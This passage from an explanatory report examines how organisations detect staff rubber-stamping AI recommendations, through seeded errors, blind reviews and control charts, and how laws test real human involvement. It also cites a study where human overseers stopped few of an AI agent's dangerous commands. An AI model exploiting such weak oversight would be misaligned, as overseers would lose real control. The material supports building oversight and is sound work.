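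Manuals and targets can reveal drift without any statistical analysis. Anyone at NaviHealth could have seen the signs in its training document and its 1 per cent target. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft of guidelines for organisations, adds another easily collected source of evidence, the number of complaints, objections and requests for a human decision. These counts will miss people who don't know that a tool was involved.

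### Choosing a baseline

Hospitals have counted overridden alerts for decades without agreeing on how to measure alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alert systems. Twelve reported the number of alerts and ten the override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

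Ray and colleagues recommend tracking appropriate responses instead. A hospital would establish a baseline and look for a statistically significant, sustained fall from it, after allowing for other influences such as a seasonal rise in workload. They describe the idea as hypothetical and call for studies to test it. This approach suits AI recommendations well because hardening is also a change over time, and a single low figure can't show that reviewers once did better.

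They also suggest comparing types of alert. In one study they discuss, clinicians wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other types, although these alerts did not have the highest override rate overall. Tired clinicians would probably dismiss every type at a similar rate, so these clinicians may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions. If so, the hospital would do better to explain that danger than to cut the number of alerts. An office could compare types of recommendation in the same way.

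When a tool is usually right, though, the share of appropriate responses barely distinguishes careful reviewers from those who accept everything. Suppose 95 per cent of the tool's recommendations are right. Careful reviewers who wrongly reject 3 per cent of those and catch 60 per cent of the errors respond appropriately in 95.2 per cent of cases. Reviewers who accept everything do so in 95.0 per cent. An office should therefore track the share of errors that reviewers catch separately from the share of right recommendations that they reject.

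### Threat image projection in airports

Airports have used seeded errors on a large scale for years. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the image again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

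The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Most screeners judge an image, not a recommendation, but Maguire and Dunn planned a US government evaluation of TIP that was closer to reviewing recommendations. It involved a baggage scanner that raises its own alarms for explosives, which screeners must then accept or reject.

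The best evidence on whether planted tests measure real performance comes from one European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to get bags containing real prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose score on the planted images was one standard deviation above average had about one and a half times the odds of finding the hidden item as an average screener.

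TIP scores can rank screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find. Screeners caught 79 per cent of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted images, some of which were unrealistically easy to spot. An office should interpret its catch rate on seeded errors the same way. A fall in this rate is informative, but a rate of 60 per cent does not mean that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the tool's real mistakes.

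Planted tests can also detect a decline within a single shift. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which detection of planted items began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on.

Tests on one person are much less precise than tests on a group. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. They found that an old formula for exams, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described how it grew. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

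k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first six months, 93 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. By the formula, 186 images would give about 0.82. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images. If caseworkers differ as much as screeners do, a caseworker who gets one seeded error a week would need almost two years of tests to reach 0.7 and nearly seven to reach 0.9.

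The tests also became less useful as screeners got better at them. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 images, because average scores had risen above 90 per cent and left little room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90 per cent. In an office, the measured catch rate could stay steady because reviewers recognised the tests, even as they missed more of the real errors.

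### How many seeded errors it takes

Suppose an office wants to know whether its catch rate has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent between two periods. The standard formula for comparing two shares, p1 and p2, gives the number of seeded errors it needs in each period:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Here m is the average of p1 and p2. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With p1 and p2 at 0.6 and 0.4, the top of the fraction is about 3.87 and the bottom is 0.04, so the office needs 97 seeded errors in each period.

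An office with 400 cases a month can't do this monthly. If it planted 97 errors among its real cases, almost one recommendation in five would be a test. At TIP's typical rate of around 3 per cent, it could plant 12.

| Fall in the catch rate | Seeded errors needed in each period | Time to collect them at 12 a month |
|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 30% | 42 | 3.5 months |
| From 60% to 40% | 97 | 8 months |
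| From 60% to 50% | About 390 | More than 2.5 years |

If the office compared single months anyway, with 12 tests in each, it would have roughly a one-in-six chance of noticing a fall from 60 to 40 per cent. So a year of monthly reports showing no fall would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

Pooling results gives offices enough data to compare one month with the next. Twenty offices that use the same tool and each plant five errors a month have 100 between them. But their tests must be equally difficult, and a pooled figure can hide a decline at one office. If reviewers at one office went from catching 60 per cent of the planted errors to catching 20 per cent, the average for all twenty would fall by only 2 points. Each office therefore also needs to compare its own results over a year or more.

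The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but a careless reviewer is likely to miss several. Suppose each reviewer gets 20 tests, and the correlation between any two of her results is 0.1. The 97 tests then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. Following the same reviewers over time removes much of this problem, because each reviewer's usual level of care then affects the results in both periods.

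### A control chart for the catch rate

An office that repeats a two-period comparison every month will eventually get a false alarm. Factories deal with this with a control chart, which plots results over time around a baseline, with limits that mark how far a result can stray before someone investigates.

Suppose a group of offices has a baseline catch rate of 60 per cent and plants 50 errors each quarter. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 7 points. A common limit is two or three standard errors below the baseline.

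| Alarm limit | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Chance of an alarm in a quarter if the catch rate is really 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 46% (two standard errors) | 3% | 84% |
| 39% (three standard errors) | 0.1% | 45% |

The 46 per cent limit would produce a false alarm about once in eight years, which seems acceptable in exchange for detecting a large fall quickly. The chart needs fewer tests than the two-period comparison because it detects only falls and assumes the baseline is known exactly. That assumption is reasonable only if the baseline comes from a few hundred earlier tests, ideally from the tool's first months.

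A slow decline can stay inside the limit for a long time, so it helps to have a second rule, such as raising the alarm after seven results in a row below the baseline. Chance alone would produce this less than once in a hundred sets of seven. Seven results take almost two years to collect if they are quarterly, or seven months if a bigger pool allows monthly results.

The baseline should stay fixed unless someone records a reason to change it. If the office recalculates it every year from the latest results, a steady decline will lower the baseline too, and the alarm may never go off.

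### Seeded errors and other active tests

A seeded error is useful only if the organisation is sure it is wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, first establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified reference copy and introduces a single known change. It then compares the AI's judgement under ordinary conditions with its judgement in an explicit audit. An office could do the same with its reviewers by telling them only some of the time to look for mistakes. If they catch 85 per cent of errors when warned and 40 per cent otherwise, they have the skill but aren't using it in ordinary reviews, and more training in the subject would probably not help.

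Some of the tests should be recommendations that are known to be right. Otherwise reviewers could raise their catch rate just by rejecting more recommendations. The airport's TIP data had this gap, because the system couldn't separate false alarms from bags that screeners had rightly stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid.

Three other tests measure the recommendation's influence in different ways.

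| Test | What to record | Sign of hardening | Other possible causes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the recommendation in a random share of cases | How often unaided decisions match the hidden recommendation | Staff agree far more often when they see it | Useful advice that corrects staff | The time for a full decision |
| Have a second person decide accepted cases blind | How often the second reviewer disagrees | Disagreement rises | Harder cases, ordinary differences of opinion | A second full review |
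| Randomise between defensible recommendations | What reviewers choose under each one | Choices follow the recommendation more closely | Better arguments from the tool | Little time, but few suitable cases |

Withholding the tool's recommendation shows how reviewers judge cases independently. Suppose they agree with the tool in 97 per cent of cases when they see its recommendation and in 80 per cent when they don't. Seeing it then raises agreement by 17 percentage points. If agreement without the recommendation later rises to 95 per cent, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers' own judgement may have moved closer to its recommendations. The office would need an outside check to tell which.

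A blind second reviewer sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision. Blind review can distinguish the two hypothetical offices that had the same override rate, one with a better model and the other with less careful staff. In 200 accepted cases from each office, a reviewer who noticed every error would find two or three in the first and about 14 in the second. If a full review takes 30 minutes, each sample takes 100 hours. Two careful people will also disagree about some cases that have no clear answer, so the office should measure how often two blind reviewers disagree before it treats disagreement with the first decision as error.

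Anthropic's trial uses randomisation between recommendations, which doesn't require wrong advice or an agreed right answer. Suppose a job centre's tool could suggest either of two equally suitable training courses. If 60 per cent of counsellors choose the first course when the tool suggests it and 40 per cent when it suggests the other, the recommendation moves choices by 20 points. A few years later the gap might be 90 points. Both options have to be acceptable for the person concerned, so the job centre couldn't randomise whether to recommend training at all.

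### Objections to testing staff

A planted error could hurt someone if it reaches a real case. The EDPS checklist allows planted errors only when the organisation can test without affecting individuals or worsening operators' performance. An office can use a copy of a closed case, block any letter or payment from the test file, and name a person to remove it. The reviewer should see the result soon afterwards, as screeners do. For urgent decisions, such as bail or emergency medicine, even a harmless test takes time away from real people. Old cases in a training session are safer, though staff who know they are in training may pay more attention.

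Staff may learn to recognise the tests. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 TIP images with and without the planted item. In about one image in six, something looked artificial, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found these badly aligned items more easily, but the overall effect was small. Without the alignment problem, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7 to an estimated 12.8 per cent.

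About 7 per cent of images looked artificial when the system projected the item into a bag, compared with about 45 per cent when it projected the item onto loose things in a tray. Test files should likewise be as messy as real ones, with old letters and missing pages, and should come up in the ordinary queue. Reviewers may easily spot a file for an invented person if they can look up the name in another database and find nothing.

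Even realistic tests can lead people to dismiss real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it planted nothing there, so they recommend keeping covert tests with real items. A reviewer might also dismiss a genuine error as another test, so she should have to correct every error she finds before learning whether it was planted.

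Monitoring also puts workers under surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm openly. The programme would then encourage the deference it was meant to detect. Airport practice gives some reason for concern. The EU requires extra training for screeners with low TIP scores, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

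An office can reduce this risk by reporting group results to managers and giving individual results only to the reviewer and a trainer. This also makes statistical sense, since few caseworkers would see enough tests for a fair individual score. Regulators may still want to know about individuals. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the British regulator wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output. The office could then run a blind second review of a flagged reviewer's cases, which might show that she was right to agree.

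Override quotas, which managers may also be tempted to set, can force reviewers to reject correct recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people are rewarded for meeting it. Suppose a tool is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and managers require an override rate of 5 per cent. In 1,000 cases, reviewers must reject 50 recommendations, but only 10 are wrong, so they must reject at least 40 correct ones. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, rightly treats both very low and very high override rates as a reason to investigate.

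### A small programme and a large one

A minimum programme for a small office would use records that are easy to keep, a few blind reviews and a pool of seeded errors shared with other offices. A large body can do all the monitoring itself. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Small office, 400 cases a month | Large body, 50,000 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | Overrides every quarter, manuals and targets once a year | All six records every month, by office |
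| Seeded errors | 5 a month, pooled with 19 other offices | 500 a month |
| Recommendation withheld | 10 cases a month | 500 cases a month |
| Blind second review of accepted cases | 10 a month | 500 a month |
| Randomised recommendations | None | Where both options are acceptable |
| Fall in the catch rate it can detect between months | 20 points, for the whole pool | About 9 points |
| Who receives the alarm | A named person outside the office's management | An oversight board and an outside auditor |
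| Who may suspend the tool | The same person | The board, or the duty supervisor until it meets |

If a decision takes 15 minutes with the recommendation and 30 without, these tests would add about 9 per cent to the small office's working time and 4 per cent to the large body's, not counting time spent preparing the test files. The increase is larger for the small office because it samples a bigger share of its cases. Its ten blind reviews cover 2.5 per cent of its decisions, below the 10 per cent of logs that the EDPS gives as an example. But they add up to 120 a year, enough to find about eight errors if 7 per cent of accepted recommendations are wrong, and one or two if 1 in 80 is.

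Someone has to collect and read the results. In 2016 the US congressional watchdog GAO found that some airports had not reported required data on screeners' tests between 2009 and 2014, and officials at the Transportation Security Administration said they did not systematically analyse results for national trends. According to GAO, part of the cause was that incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading had kept TIP results out of the national database. A small office that pools its results with other offices should therefore check that those offices receive them.

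The alarm should go to someone other than the manager whose targets depend on the tool's speed. That person should first check whether the model, the cases, the staff or the difficulty of the tests has changed. If none of these explains the fall in the catch rate, she can order blind reviews of cases accepted since the last good result and reopen any that were wrong. Meanwhile, she could hide each recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. That is less disruptive than turning the tool off, but it didn't help the physicians classifying heart sounds, so she should keep measuring the catch rate.

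She should suspend the tool if the catch rate doesn't recover, or at once if people may be coming to serious harm. The EDPS checklist also calls for giving the operators who supervise a system "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a general fault. A reviewer who notices a dangerous pattern shouldn't have to wait for the next quarterly chart before stopping the system.

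The power to suspend the tool is of little use if the office can't work without it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, suggests having a manual fallback and agreeing how long it will be used while developers fix the system. An office that has cut its staff to match the tool's speed won't have time to decide every case manually, so it should settle in advance which cases can safely be delayed.

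## How the law tests whether a person really decided

Organisations can have a legal reason to keep a reviewer who changes nothing. Many duties apply only to decisions that software makes on its own, so having a person confirm each result may exempt the whole system. Courts, regulators and legislatures have tried several ways to distinguish such a reviewer from one who really decides.

### Decisions that are "solely" automated

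Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

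A literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 gives organizations a reason to have people rubber-stamp automated decisions. A lender whose software refuses 1,000 people a month must give all of them these safeguards. If it pays a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal, it can argue that Article 22 no longer applies.

British law now tests whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that depends on whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't count. In its review of automated recruitment, the ICO found that most employers believed they were using their tools only to support decisions, but the evidence suggested that the decisions were solely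 automated. In its complaint about the IPIC immigration tool, Privacy International raises the same question about caseworkers.

California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also exempt systems with a human reviewer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business is exempt if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. None of these conditions depends on how often the reviewer disagrees with the system or whether she notices its mistakes, so a conscientious reviewer who catches only 10 per cent of them could meet all three.

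### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had assessed her. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept secret how it weighted the information it used. It also said it only gave its customers information and they made the decisions. When the data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, she went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

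In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in case C-634/21, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had told the Court of Justice that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

The Court treated the score as the decision so that the applicant would have rights against SCHUFA, which knows how the score is calculated. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, she would have a right to an explanation from the lender, which doesn't have that information, and SCHUFA would owe her none.

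A bank employee's signature therefore no longer protects the agency. But the Court didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision, and it took the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice as given. The agency's duties also depend on how lenders use its scores. The same score may count as a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a certain number, but not if the bank treats it as a minor factor.

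The judgment concerned two separate organisations. Its reasoning could also apply to an employer whose own software scores applicants before a manager confirms the result, because there too the real choice comes before the formal one. The Court did not decide that question, and the gap in legal protection is smaller in such a case because the employer already has the score and makes the final decision.

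### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates the conditions in which the reviewer works. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, recruitment and public benefits. Their providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
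- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system

The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses just mentioned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

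Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but sets no standard for how well they do it. The testers in Anthropic's coding study could refuse any command, yet they stopped only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones. A warning about automation bias and a short training course may largely meet the duty to keep people aware of it. The Act also requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the system and its reviewer are together.

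The Act still has a version of the "solely" problem, because a system on the high-risk list is exempt from the duties if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The Act limits this exemption by treating any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role when a decision based on its output seriously affects them, even if a person made the final choice.

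### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, applies whether or not a decision was solely automated. It covers any tool that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending.

The law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It excludes advertising, fraud prevention, and tools that only summarise information for a person to read. Bail and sentencing are not on the list, so the law would not help a defendant in Loomis's position.

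As with Virginia's ticked box, a single file often can't show whether an output affected the decision. Colorado's attorney general addressed this in rules dated 19 November 2026, which place the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the tool (the "deployer" in the law).

Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it gives a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

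- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out her own review
- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output

One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The rules still presume that the scores influenced her, because she saw them while deciding. She can probably rebut that presumption if she has evidence of her review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

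The words "before or during" give employers a reason to change when managers see the score. If a manager sees it only after making a final decision, the presumption doesn't seem to apply. If she records a provisional decision, looks at the score and may then change her mind, the presumption does seem to apply, though her dated note would help rebut it.

The earlier October draft had a narrower trigger, presuming influence only if the output was also "consistent with the outcome", according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that this "penalizes accuracy" because it would apply to a trained reviewer who had reached the tool's conclusion on independent grounds.

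He had a point, since careful reviewers of a good tool will nearly always agree with it. In the wording Staney quotes, the adopted rule no longer makes the presumption depend on agreement. The presumption now covers every score a decision-maker sees, and the deployer can offer disagreement in rebuttal. But disagreement is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because a person can move towards a suggestion without adopting it, as the pathologists did.

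The evidence on the list mostly concerns how the person worked, but an AI can still sway someone who works carefully. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had expertise, authority, time and plenty of data, and could have documented all four, yet they usually sided with the agent. Colorado's test should catch a manager who confirms a list in seconds, but most of those analysts would probably pass it.

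If the presumption stands, the deployer has extra duties, but this does not mean that it discriminated or decided wrongly. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain plainly what part the tool played. People may then ask for human review, which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Staney, the deployer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist".

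The statute has a second, stricter test that applies only when somebody asks for a review after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained, consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also be someone who "does not default to the system output", which is the closest any of these laws comes to describing rubber-stamping.

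PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules cover automated decisions about existing accounts as well as the original decision to lend, and that they specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but may have little force at first. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. Staney adds that in early December 2026 the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order had suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, notes that xAI filed the suit in April against the law this one replaced.

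### Public bodies and rules they never adopted

Long before these statutes, courts dealt with officials who had discretion but never used it. In English law, a public authority may not *fetter its discretion*, which means binding itself in advance to decide every case the same way.

The leading case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), concerned grants for industrial equipment. The ministry refused to pay for any item costing less than £25, so British Oxygen got nothing for the more than £4 million it had spent on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords sided with the ministry. Lord Reid said that an authority with a great many applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

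A policy that allows exceptions on paper can still fail this test. In *R v Warwickshire County Council, ex parte Collymore* (1995), the council's policy on student grants allowed for exceptions, but none of the appeals made over several years had succeeded. The court held that the council had applied the policy too rigidly. An override rate of zero can therefore be evidence in court that a policy is applied too rigidly, although weak appeals would also produce that rate.

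Authorities must also make up their own minds. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on good farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. A caseworker who always follows a supplier's score might be in a similar position, but the score may be only information that the authority has good reason to trust, rather than a choice by another official, like the minister's objection.

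American law focuses on whether a policy is a binding rule, rather than on how officials use their discretion. Federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it can bind anyone, but they can issue policy statements without doing so. If an agency calls something guidance but applies it as binding, a court may treat it as a rule and set it aside because the public never had a chance to comment.

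In *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988), a federal appeals court considered whether an agency had treated a model as a binding rule. McLouth had asked the Environmental Protection Agency to take its treated sludge off the list of hazardous wastes. The agency used a mathematical model to predict how far contaminants would spread through groundwater, and described the model as a policy, not a binding rule. The court disagreed, giving more weight to the agency's actions than to its description of the model. The agency's later decisions showed that it treated the model's results as final.

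A recommendation that hardens inside an agency could fall under either doctrine, but the remedies differ. An English court would usually send the case back for someone to consider it properly, which helps the person who sued but may leave the practice in place. An American court can require the agency to propose the rule publicly. That remedy applies to everyone the rule affects, although the agency may adopt the same rule after reading the comments. Neither doctrine ordinarily applies to private lenders and insurers, so neither would have covered most lenders' use of the mortgage cutoff of 620.

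Two American law articles explain why software often escapes the second doctrine. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes a benefits system that Colorado introduced in 2004. Programmers translating the state's rules into code introduced more than 900 incorrect ones. Some caseworkers had to ask applicants whether they were beggars, a question with no basis in Colorado law. Nobody had proposed these rules or invited comments on them, because nobody thought of programming as making policy. Citron's remedies include an audit trail of the rules the system applied, training about automation bias for the officials who hear appeals, and a requirement that those officials explain in detail how far they relied on the software.

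In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Mulligan and Bamberger trace the problem back to procurement. Agencies buy machine-learning systems much as they buy office equipment, through procedures designed to get good value. But someone has to choose which outcome a model predicts, which data it learns from and how many false alarms are acceptable. If the supplier makes those choices, they become public policy without officials or citizens having considered them. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make these choices openly and to buy systems that let staff question the output as they use it.

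Their argument applies even if every reviewer is diligent. A caseworker can reject a score in one case, but she can't change what the score measures. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had a related concern when it objected that parliament had left the profiling method to a minister.

### Whether requiring a reviewer helps

Most of these tests assume that a real human decision protects people. Green, whose work on harmful overrides came up earlier, doubts it. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial tools. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker instead of the people who chose the tool.

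Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do what the oversight policy expects. The public or its representatives would then have a say before the agency went ahead. An office that had never measured how often its reviewers catch the algorithm's errors would have trouble meeting the second requirement.

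Sele and Chugunova tested part of this argument in an online experiment published in 2024. They gave 292 people a prediction task and let them choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. Being able to monitor and adjust the algorithm's recommendation raised their preference for it by 7 percentage points. But the final predictions became less accurate, and participants were less likely to step in when the recommendations were worst.

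The option to intervene made the algorithm more attractive and the results worse, as Green's argument would predict. But the increase was modest, and the participants were choosing help for their own task. The experiment doesn't show how people feel about an algorithm that decides whether they get a loan, or whether a legislature would approve a bad tool because the bill mentioned human oversight.

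Review is also meant to let people contest mistakes, and Green's evidence on oversight and this experiment both count less strongly against that purpose. Someone refused a benefit often knows something that isn't in the file, such as that the income on record belongs to a former partner, and has a strong motive to say so. Her objection gives the reviewer a specific claim to check, instead of a long queue to search for a rare error.

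Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. If 60 per cent of those wrongly refused ask for a review, and 10 per cent of the others do, the reviewer will receive 30 well-founded requests and 95 unfounded ones. About one in four of her files then contains an error, compared with one in twenty among all refusals. If she catches 60 per cent of the errors, she will correct one for every 7 files she reads. If she had to check all 1,000 refusals and caught the same share of errors, she would correct one for every 33.

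The gain depends on people knowing whether they have a case. If wrongly refused applicants ask for a review no more often than the others, the files the reviewer sees are no more likely to contain errors than a random sample. Even if 60 per cent of wrongly refused applicants asked, this office would correct only 18 of its 50 mistakes. In the Medicare figures, patients or their care providers appealed just 18 per cent of refusals for nursing-home admission.

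Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules in October 2026, argues that to appeal a decision, people need to know its grounds and be able to investigate what may be wrong with it. Thornhill also wants deployers to record what their reviewers actually considered. Colorado's statute helps people correct wrong facts about themselves but does not require a deployer to correct a score or a prediction, so an applicant whose facts are right but whose score is misleading has to rely on the human review.

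None of this guarantees a good answer, and the Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) warns that people don't always decide better or more transparently than algorithms. But a right to contest gives the organisation evidence of errors it would otherwise miss, and it doesn't depend on staff staying alert through hundreds of routine cases.

### What each test would make an organisation measure

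An organisation that wanted to know where it stood would need different records for each test.

| Test | What it turns on | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | How far outcomes change with the score |
| ICO's meaningful involvement | Whether a person can really influence the result | Time per case, powers, competence, reasons for accepting |
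| California's human involvement | Whether the reviewer understands and analyses the output and can change the decision | Training records, information she consulted, powers |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Tests of the design with real users |
| Colorado's presumption | Whether the decision-maker saw the output and did substantial work of her own | A log of each decision: what she read, for how long, and when she saw the score |
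| English rule on fettering | Whether the authority listens to new arguments | How often representations change the outcome |
| American rule on guidance | Whether the agency treats the guidance as settling cases | Departures, internal instructions, staff targets |

None of them explicitly requires measuring the catch rate, although Article 14's aim of effective oversight is hard to verify without it. Most concern the reviewer's powers and working conditions, which are easier to document. SCHUFA and Colorado's requirement that the output affect the outcome come closest to addressing what caused the decision.

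Staff can agree with a score without relying on it much. Suppose a lender refuses 97 per cent of applicants who score below a cutoff and 3 per cent of those above it. When it hides the score in a random sample of cases, its staff still refuse 90 per cent of the low scorers. Seeing the score adds only 7 percentage points, so the staff mostly reach the same view themselves. At a second lender that also refuses 97 per cent of low scorers, staff who can't see the score refuse only half of them, so seeing it adds 47 points.

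Only the first lender has a good argument that it does not draw strongly on the score. The Court of Justice has not said whether it would look at the 97 per cent or at the difference. In Colorado both lenders would face the presumption. The evidence Staney lists concerns how a person reached a particular decision, so it is uncertain how much an office-wide experiment would count. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also accepted other contemporaneous evidence. If the final rules do the same, the first lender might use its experiment alongside the file, but the second lender's experiment would be good evidence against it.
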